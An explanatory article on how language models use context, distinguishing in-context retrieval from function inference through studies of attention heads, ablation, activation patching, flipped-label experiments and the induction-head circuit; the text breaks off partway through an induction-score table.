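# In-context retrieval and in-context learning as distinct capabilities of language models

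## What it means for a language model to use its context

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, called its context or prompt, and estimates what comes next. The same model can behave very differently depending on the prompt. *In-context learning* refers to any improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the prompt, with no change to the model itself. The term covers two abilities that are easy to confuse: copying an answer already in the prompt, and working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new case.

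Consider a prompt of random words that starts over partway through:

> lamp 47 river tax bolt green lamp 47 river tax bolt

The natural continuation is "green". General knowledge doesn't help here, because the words are in no meaningful order. The model only has to find the earlier "bolt" in the prompt and repeat the word that followed it, which is called *in-context retrieval*.

Now consider a list of pairs:

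> France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru →

The model has to determine from three pairs that the right-hand word is the capital of the left-hand one, then produce the capital of Peru, which it can only have learned in training. "Lima" is nowhere in this prompt, and repeating a word that followed an earlier arrow gives a wrong answer. This use of context is *function inference*, where a "function" is, as in mathematics, a mapping from inputs to outputs.

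Researchers use both kinds of prompt as tests. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses repeated random tokens to identify induction heads, the components that find and copy in this way. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) assembles more than 40 tasks, including country to capital, word to antonym and English to French.

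### Tokens and loss

Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, for most of its models, a context of 1,024 tokens. After each token, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs the model on a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

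The *loss* measures how badly a prediction went. For the token $x_t$ at position $t$ it is

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred, and zero if it gave a probability of one. Suppose a longer version of the random-word prompt has each token of its first half drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257. On average, no model can get below about 10.8 nats per token in that half, since that is the logarithm of 50,257. In the second half, a model that copies the first half well can get close to zero, and all of that drop comes from context. In ordinary text, a drop in loss never isolates the effect of context this well, because the model can already predict much of the text from grammar and general knowledge.

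### Attention heads and the residual stream

The standard design for language models is the *transformer*. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector over a series of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer contains a set of *attention heads*, followed by a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

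Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the contribution of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ that of head number $j$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Since each head's contribution is a separate term in a sum, an experimenter can take out one term, or swap it for another, and leave the rest of the layer alone.

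Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which. A model needs attention to use earlier text in both the random-word and capitals examples, which is why so much of the research on in-context learning is a search for particular heads.

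A head works with three kinds of vector. At position $i$ it forms a *query*, roughly a description of what to look for. Each position $j$ up to and including $i$ supplies a *key*, which the head compares with the query, and a *value*, which is the content to pass along. In one line:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big).$$

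Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual-stream vectors that the head reads, $W_Q x_i$ is the query, $W_K x_j$ is a key and $W_V x_j$ is a value. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Real models also rescale the scores before this step. If the query at the third position matches the three available keys with scores of 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the head's output is mostly the first position's value.

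Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information it moves. For the random words, a useful head at the second "bolt" would put most of its weight on "green" and pass on that word's identity. In the capitals prompt, no position holds the word "Lima", so a head that only passes on the identity of earlier words cannot produce the answer.

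### Weights, context and checkpoints

The matrices in these formulas are part of the model's *weights*. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The queries, keys, values and residual-stream vectors are *activations*, which the model computes anew for each prompt.

Fine-tuning and prompting can both get a model to do a new task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, typically using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few examples in the context. Whatever the model "learns" from them exists only in its activations and is lost when the prompt is removed.

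Weights do change during training, and researchers often save copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way. By running the same test on each checkpoint, they can work out when an ability appeared and whether a particular head formed at the same time. More checkpoints make the dating more precise. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models for 10,000 steps and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps. They had only about 15 for their large models, which went up to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and warned that two events coinciding is weaker evidence with so few checkpoints. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used eight checkpoints from the 143,000-step training runs of Pythia, a family of openly available models.

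### Ablation and activation patching

Checkpoints can only show that two things happened together. Researchers test whether a behaviour depends on a component by interfering with that component while the model runs.

*Ablation* disables an attention head. For example, a head might put most of its attention weight on "green" at the second "bolt" in the random-word prompt. We can replace that head's output with its average output over many other prompts and run the model again. If the probability of "green" falls from, say, 0.9 to 0.2, the copying depended on that head. This is mean ablation, the main method of Yin and Steinhardt. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and random ablation replaces it with the output of another head. Zero ablation is cruder because it can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the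 head's function.

A small effect from an ablation is harder to interpret than a large one, because the disabled head may still be important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which normally contribute little to a task but take over when an experimenter disables the head that usually does it. They cite one study in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution.

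*Activation patching* is more selective than ablation. It replaces a component's activation with the one that the same component produced on a different prompt. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by its saved Louvre version and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which of them carry information about the landmark. Ablating the same components would also disturb everything else they carry, such as the fact that the sentence is in English or that it is about a location. Patching preserves that information because the two prompts share it.

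Patching activations from a normal prompt into a spoiled one tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while patching from the spoiled prompt into the normal one tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can give different results for the same component. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one recovers the behaviour, but spoiling one has no effect. If the job needs both heads, spoiling one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't recover it.

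Todd and colleagues applied the sufficiency test to function inference. For the capitals prompt, they would shuffle the right-hand words, pairing France with Nairobi and Japan with Paris, which leaves no consistent rule to infer. They would then replace one head's output with its average output on correctly paired prompts. If the probability of "Lima" rises, that head carries information about which function the examples demonstrate.

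*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares several ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the result in such experiments, and finds that the choice can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It also gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt make the model behave abnormally, which would make the conclusions unreliable.

### Two meanings of "in-context learning"

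An experimenter who disables a head still has to decide what to measure afterwards. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 led to two different measures, and researchers have called both "in-context learning".

Brown and colleagues took using context to mean picking up a task from demonstrations. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with some examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. They called this *few-shot* learning, and their tasks ranged from translation to unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic. The measure is accuracy on a task the experimenter has chosen. Yin and Steinhardt study function inference with a version of this measure that gives the model ten input-output pairs, then a query whose answer is not in the prompt.

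Kaplan and colleagues plotted the loss on ordinary text, with no task in it, at each position in the 1,024-token context. They found that the loss falls steadily, roughly as a power law in the position, because later tokens have more text before them and so are easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues took this falling loss as their definition of in-context learning. They preferred it because it is more general than few-shot learning and does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate any specific behaviour.

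To get a single number they compared two positions, the 50th token and the 500th, a choice they described as somewhat arbitrary. Yin and Steinhardt later named this quantity the *token-loss difference*. The formula, as given in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), is

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

averaged in practice over many texts (10,000 in Yin and Steinhardt's case). A positive value means that the longer context helped. Olsson and colleagues used the opposite sign: their "in-context learning score" is the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, so a more negative score is better. To add to the confusion, they word it the other way round at one point in the same paper.

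In Olsson and colleagues' fully trained models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was roughly 0.4 nats, which means the models gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The difference was about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, and it cancels out in the subtraction. The token-loss difference therefore measures only what the text after the 50th token adds, not how well a model uses context overall.

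It also combines everything that earlier text can contribute. Olsson and colleagues illustrate their work with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursley" recurs. Once the name has appeared, a model can complete it by copying, and the loss on its later tokens falls. The average also reflects what the model has picked up about the topic, the style and who "she" refers to. Better predictions on a list of countries and capitals would count too, but such lists are presumably rare in ordinary text, so even a large gain in function inference might barely change the average.

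Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) defend the wide usage in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They argue that any sequence in which context non-trivially helps with later predictions requires some form of in-context learning. This includes repeating a single item after a delay, few-shot learning and more. Yin and Steinhardt reserve "in-context learning" for few-shot performance and want a separate name for the falling loss. The wide usage does no harm as long as each ability and measure it covers also has its own name. For several years, researchers used the same name for few-shot performance and the falling loss, which led to much of the later disagreement about which mechanism is responsible for in-context learning.

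Few-shot accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model learned a new task from the prompt or merely recognized one from its training. Brown and colleagues said in a footnote that their terms were meant to stay neutral on this question. A model that answers "Lima" after examples of countries and their capitals very likely saw many such pairs in training. Its success is good evidence that it can tell which familiar relation the examples point to, but little evidence of how it would handle a relation it had never seen.

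## Retrieval and function inference defined, with the cases between them

A model can answer "Lima" to the capitals prompt without using the examples, because it tends to continue "Peru →" that way. To work out how a model reached an answer, researchers need to define retrieval and function inference so that the two predict different answers.

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, followed by a query $x$. In-context retrieval scores how well each $x_j$ matches the query, then outputs the $y$ that belongs to the best match:

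$$\hat y = y_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \, s(x, x_j).$$

Here $s$ can be any measure of similarity. With the repeated random words, each $x_j$ is a word, $y_j$ is the word after it, and $s$ is 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise.

Function inference uses the pairs to form an estimate $\hat f$ of the function behind them, and applies that estimate to the query:

$$\hat f = A\big((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\big), \qquad \hat y = \hat f(x),$$

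where $A$ stands for whatever procedure turns examples into a function. Retrieval can only output something that is already in the prompt. Function inference has no such limit.

### Copying and rules on the same numbers

A prompt might contain the pairs 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6. If the query is 2, retrieval finds an exact match and outputs 4. Doubling the query also gives 4, so the answer doesn't show which ability the model used. If the query is 5, no example matches exactly. Copying the output of the nearest example, 3→6, gives 6, while doubling gives 10.

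An attention head can carry out this kind of retrieval, because its output is a weighted average of the values it reads. If the values are simply the labels, and the match scores depend on how close the numbers are, the output is

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, y_j, \qquad a_j(x) = \frac{e^{-\beta (x - x_j)^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta (x - x_k)^2}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the head's weights concentrate on close matches. For the query 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weights on the three labels are about 0.16, 0.32 and 0.52, and the output is 4.7. With $\beta = 1$, the last weight is 0.993 and the output is 5.99. As one weight approaches 1, the average approaches a copy of that label.

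The average can never exceed 6. Since the weights are positive and add up to one, and no label is larger than 6,

$$\sum_j a_j y_j \;\le\; \sum_j a_j \cdot 6 \;=\; 6.$$

This limit holds however the head computes its weights, so a better similarity measure doesn't help. But it applies only to averaging stored labels. A transformer can output 10, because a real head can rescale its values and the MLP after it can transform the result further.

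The same argument works for labels that are words. The average becomes a vote in which each word receives the total weight of the positions that hold it, so a word that appears at none of them receives zero weight.

A model can output a number that isn't in the prompt without inferring a rule. For the query 2.5 and $\beta = 1$, the weighted average is about 4.8, which doesn't appear in the prompt but is close to the 5 that doubling gives. Queries outside the range of the examples are a much better test of whether the model inferred a rule.

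### Task recognition and task learning

A model that answers 10 has inferred a function, but it surely met doubling many times in training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divide the use of examples into *task recognition*, which applies what the model already knows once the examples have identified the task, and *task learning*, which picks up a new mapping from the examples. They define recognition by the condition

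$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big).$$

The model's prediction depends on which inputs and labels are in the prompt, but not on which label goes with which input. For example, film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if the labels are shuffled.

This condition is a little too strict if recognition means selecting a function the model already has. Suppose the inputs are "hot" and "cold" and the outputs are "cold" and "hot". The same two sets of words would also fit the task of repeating the input, so only the pairing shows that the task is to give the opposite. But a model that uses the pairing to choose between two tasks it can already do has not learned either one from the prompt. Such cases therefore count as task recognition here, and task learning requires a mapping that training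 did not supply.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, draw the line in the same place, under the names *skill recognition* and *skill learning*. They describe recognition as Bayesian inference, following earlier theoretical work:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

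A concept here is a function the model acquired in training. The examples determine how much probability each concept gets, and the prediction is an average over the concepts, weighted by those probabilities. For instance, France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo and Kenya → Nairobi fit "capital of" and "largest city in" equally well. Adding Australia → Canberra would rule out "largest city in", because Australia's largest city is Sydney. The answer for Peru is Lima under both concepts, so it can't show which one the model favors.

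For skill learning, the survey discusses experiments in which researchers train transformers from scratch on sequences of inputs and outputs from randomly chosen functions. This gives the researchers full control over which functions the model is trained on. But most of the models have fewer than six layers, and they are never trained on ordinary text.

Other authors use these terms differently. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) applies "retrieval-based ICL" to a model that handles a task from its training set. This is task recognition, which need not involve copying from the prompt. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) uses "task recognition" for identifying the set of possible labels. It reports that induction heads overlap far more with the heads that identify this set than with those that favour the correct label over the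 others.

### Cases near the line

Some tasks need both abilities. In this prompt, the task is to pick the animal:

> lamp, horse, river → horse; cloud, table, goat → goat; fox, spoon, brick →

Researchers call a task like this *extractive* because the answer is in the prompt, and a task like mapping a country to its capital *abstractive* because the answer isn't. In the extractive task, looking up an earlier answer would give "horse" or "goat", so the model has to infer what to look for before it can copy "fox". But it could also answer correctly without inferring the rule "pick the animal", either by copying whichever of the three words is most similar to the earlier answers or by guessing, which would succeed a third of the time.

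Task recognition is sufficient for mapping a country to its capital, while retrieval is sufficient only if the prompt contains the answer. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that models could recognize this task even when no example in the prompt was similar to the query, which fits recognition better than a search for the nearest match. An experimenter should still check how often the model outputs "Lima" without any examples, since the examples may not have been necessary.

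Sentiment classification with meaningless labels is harder to place:

> The film was a joy → foo; I walked out halfway → bar; Best thing I've seen all year →

The answer, "foo", is in the prompt. A model can find it by retrieval if $s$ compares sentences by sentiment rather than wording. It can also find it by function inference, working out that "foo" stands for positive. Both methods give the same answer to every possible review, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

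Looking up a fact about a named person requires only retrieval. If a text says that Ana keeps a parrot and Ben keeps a tortoise, no rule connects the names to the animals, so the model has to find the right sentence. A model that always repeats the last animal would still be right about Ben, so the experimenter has to ask about Ana too. If the person is famous, the model might know the answer from training and get it right without using the text.

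The last case is copying the query itself, as in "apple → apple, river → river, stone →". The answer is in the prompt, but retrieving the label of an earlier example gives "apple" or "river", which is wrong. The model has to recognize that the task is to repeat the input, and then copy it. A model might also answer correctly just because it tends to repeat recent words. Testing it with examples of a different task, such as giving opposites, would show this, because it would still repeat the query.

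Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, measured how often such overlaps occur in a task they designed. They trained a small transformer on equations such as "dc = c", in which letters stand for elements of a mathematical group (a set with an operation similar to multiplication) and change meaning from one prompt to the next. To complete "dp =", the model can copy the answer from an earlier "dp = p", or infer it from "dc = c", which shows that d works like the number one in multiplication. Copying could answer about 45 percent of queries when the prompt contained 50 equations, and about 90 percent when it contained 200.

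To rule out copying, they tested the model on prompts that contained neither the queried equation nor its mirror image, "pd =". Accuracy was still nearly perfect. With only 16 letters in use, the correct letter will often appear somewhere in a long prompt, so its presence there doesn't prove that the model retrieved it.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

The experiments that led researchers to separate these abilities began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring the answers, on up to 26 datasets. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all of them. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and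 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

Other changes to the examples reduced performance more. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, and that the mapping from inputs to labels comes from training.

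Random labels are a mild test, though. When a task has two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the examples don't consistently contradict what the model learned in training. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. This preserved 92 to 100 percent of the benefit of examples in three comparisons, but in another, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Suppose the query is a favourable film review. The answers that recognition and learning predict depend on the labels in the examples:

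| Labels in the examples | Label after a favourable review | Task recognition alone predicts | Task learning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive | positive |
| Random | positive or negative | positive | no consistent answer |
| Flipped | negative | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | no consistent answer | foo |

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran the flipped-label and meaningless-label conditions with 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed flipped examples would score below 50 percent on two-way tasks. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent when all the labels were flipped. It would have scored about 10 percent if it had followed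 the flipped labels perfectly, so it mostly, but not completely, adopted the new mapping. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to about chance.

Small models did much worse with "foo" and "bar" than with ordinary labels, while large ones did only slightly worse. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models were near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance at 540 billion.

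Fine-tuning PaLM to follow instructions (instruction tuning) made it better at using meaningless labels but worse at following flipped ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) later found that fine-tuning on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones, even though this training included no flipped labels. This suggests that instruction tuning had left the ability to use the pairings intact but made models rely more on what the labels usually mean.

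Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and meaningless labels on 16 datasets and three model families, with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They reassigned the meaningless labels for each prompt, in case a symbol such as "0" already had a negative association. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for small models, but it stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more examples. With meaningless labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones.

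This is good evidence that models do two different things when they read examples, and that size affects the two differently, but it is weaker evidence that models learn new functions. A model that labels favourable reviews "foo" can already judge sentiment and only has to learn the new label. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that models may be mapping the examples back to concepts from training, which would make what the paper calls "task learning" an advanced form of task recognition.

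### Replications on newer models

Later work has mostly overturned the idea that labels hardly matter. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment on the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, with as many examples as would fit in the context, and measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, random labels reduced the log of this probability on all nine tasks, by between 0.04 and 0.80. On a set of film reviews, the reduction was 0.51, so correct labels made the right answer about 1.7 times as probable as random labels did.

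They suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes much less confident. Random labels do more harm as the number of examples grows, and the earlier study used 16. They also affect larger models more, and only one model in that study had more than 20 billion parameters. Some of its models may also have been close to guessing on some tasks, so random labels could not have lowered their accuracy much.

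Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen, which was to identify who wrote each message in a private conversation between two of the authors. The LLaMA-2 models did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The models may have known in general how writing styles differ, but they had to learn these two people's styles from the prompt. This is some of the clearest evidence for task learning in a model trained on ordinary text. But when the labels contradicted what a model had learned in training, performance improved with more examples and then levelled off. The authors found no instructions that fully solved this.

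Results with flipped labels vary with the size of the model and the number of examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight examples. Flipping the labels lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on film reviews from 92.5 to 47.4 percent. That is close to chance, so the examples disrupted the usual mapping without establishing the opposite one. Eight examples may be too few to do that. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model eventually followed flipped sentiment labels, but needed substantially more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) used 16 examples and again found that flipped labels affect larger models more.

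How well a model learns flipped labels also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a yes-or-no puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. It found that models struggled severely with flipped labels when they were only prompted, and did much better when they were fine-tuned. By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some that don't use attention, could learn flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text.

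Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples that all had the same wrong label. Six models of up to 8 billion parameters then scored at most 12 percent on telling dogs from cats, against 51 to 86 percent with balanced labels. Liu also labelled the examples with a mixture of five nonsense words. Four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2 percent on the correct answer, "dog". Liu interprets this as retrieval from the set of labels in the prompt. But a model that had inferred "the answer is always one of these words" would behave the same way, so the result doesn't show which ability the models used.

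Another of Liu's findings looks more like copying. When seven examples had the wrong label, a single correct example raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent if it came last and had no effect if it came first. A procedure that weighted all eight examples equally when estimating a function would not depend on their order.

### Could inference be retrieval with a better similarity measure?

In the definition of retrieval, $s$ need not compare surface features. If a model has learned in training to judge well which sentences are alike, then finding the most similar example and copying its label could explain most of the results with "foo" and "bar". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue for this view in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* They say that the model infers a similarity measure from the prompt and uses it to retrieve a label, but that this works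 only if the underlying function is of a kind the model was trained on.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found this kind of mechanism in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. As a model processes the examples, about twenty attention heads in its middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as favourable or unfavourable, into the position of the label that follows. At the query, about ninety heads in later layers attend to labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence and copy them, so the class serves as the key and the label as the value.

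They tested this by patching activations between prompts that differed in a single sentence. Replacing one example's sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping the example's label, shifted the log-probability gap between the two answers by 2.87 nats. Patching only the keys at the label positions, in the layers where the later heads read them, reproduced 2.35 nats of that shift. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class shifted the gap by only 0.08 nats. So the model stores and matches the class, and other details of the sentence hardly affect the answer.

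A much simpler program can also reproduce a lot of the improvement that a language model gets from examples. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models classify political texts, giving them the labelled examples most similar to each new text. They compared this with a vote among the labels of the same examples, without a language model reading them. On two of their three datasets, the vote recovered 74 to 93 percent of the improvement that the examples gave Mistral-7B. However, choosing examples by similarity favours the vote, and a similar score doesn't show that the model works the same way.

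In classification, then, the two abilities are hard to separate. Every correct label is already in the prompt, and a sufficiently good similarity measure $s$ can always find it. But the right measure depends on how the examples are labeled. If the same reviews were labeled by length or language instead of sentiment, the model would have to match them on that property. Working out from the examples which property matters is itself function inference, so the retrieval account still requires inference to choose $s$.

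Retrieval and function inference lead to different predictions when the answer is absent from the prompt. Copying or averaging 2, 4 and 6 cannot produce 10, whatever similarity measure is used, and neither operation can produce "Lima" from Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi. Recalling "Lima" from the model's weights would be retrieval in a different sense, because the answer would not come from the context.

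A model can also retrieve labels without being able to infer the function behind them when every label is in the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B words labelled by a random linear mapping, with ten possible labels. The mapping corresponded to no familiar property of the words, and the model's accuracy on new words was close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. It did much better when the same ten pairs repeated, so that it could look up each answer. A smaller model could do the harder task after training on it, so the task was learnable. Llama-3-8B could evidently retrieve labels for words it had seen in the prompt, but could not learn this unfamiliar function well enough to label new ones.

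## How induction heads copy tokens and words

The simplest and best understood form of in-context retrieval is continuing a repeated sequence such as "lamp 47 river tax bolt green lamp 47 river tax bolt". Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and worked out how they do this. They called the head that does the copying an *induction head*, after the inductive inference that if B followed A earlier in the text, B will probably follow A again.

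### The two-layer circuit

Take any sequence of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B. The circuit uses one head in each layer:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. At B, the residual stream then contains both "this token is B" and "the token before this one was A".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the second A from the current token. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B amounts to "preceded by A". The query matches this key, and the head puts most of its attention on B.
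3. The value at B carries B's own identity. The induction head passes it to the second A, which makes the model more likely to predict B next.

A simplified version shows how the match works. Let each token $t$ have a vector $e(t)$ of length one, at right angles to the vectors of all other tokens. After the first layer, position $j$ holds

$$x_j = e(t_j) + P\,e(t_{j-1}),$$

where the matrix $P$ puts the previous token's vector into a part of the residual stream that the token's own vector doesn't use. The induction head's keys read only that part, while its queries read the current token. The match score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

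$$s_{ij} = \beta\; e(t_i)\cdot e(t_{j-1}) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } t_{j-1} = t_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At the second "bolt" in the random-word prompt, "green" is the only one of the 11 available positions that comes right after a "bolt". With $\beta = 5$, the softmax gives "green" a weight of 0.94 and the other ten positions 0.006 each.

The attention score depends only on whether two tokens are the same, not on which tokens they are or how often one follows the other in ordinary text, so the circuit also works on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random sequences repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token that would come next. When the current token hasn't appeared before, the heads attend to the first position in the text and do almost nothing.

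Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second version of the circuit in GPT-2. In this version, the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This requires information about position in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but the models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not.

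### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at each position can encode only the token there and its position. The key at "green" has no information about the word before it, so a head at the second "bolt" can't identify "green" as the right place to attend to.

One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying heads. These attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, based on training statistics, and make the model more likely to predict them. This is little use for random tokens, where no word is a more plausible successor to "bolt" than any other. It also causes characteristic mistakes. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

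Adding more heads to the single layer doesn't help much. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can do this kind of copying on sequences of length $n$ only if

$$h \cdot m \cdot p \;\ge\; c\,n,$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $c$ a constant. So the model has to grow in proportion to the text. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed while $p$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

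The proof measures how much information has to pass through the heads. It uses a sequence that alternates between markers and secret bits. Every marker is 0 except one, which is a question mark, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The correct continuation is the bit that followed the first question mark.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the end is a weighted average in which no term depends on both a marker and its neighbouring bit. Someone who knew only the bits could therefore summarize their contribution in about $h \cdot m \cdot p$ bits, without knowing where the question mark was. The model must be able to recover any of the $k$ secret bits from that summary, so the summary needs at least $k$ bits. The number of secret bits is about half the sequence length $n$, so $h \cdot m \cdot p$ must grow with $n$.

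The theorem still allows a very large one-layer model to copy within short texts. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) restates the limit, but uses "induction head" for a whole transformer that completes the pattern. In most research on language models, including the work below, the term refers to a single attention head.

### How to recognize an induction head

Elhage and colleagues could read the circuit off the weights of their small models, which is much harder in large models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by how they behave on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head has to do two things:

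- **Prefix matching:** it attends from the current token to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of it.
- **Copying:** its output raises the *logit* of the token it attends to, which is the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability.

The tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a head could attend to likely next words without matching anything.

An *induction score* measures prefix matching. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, compute it by showing the model a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ tokens twice in a row. If $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, the score of a head is

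$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

For a small example, take $N = 3$ and the sequence A B C A B C. The formula uses two rows of the attention matrix:

| Attention from | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | A (4) | B (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
| B (5) | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 |

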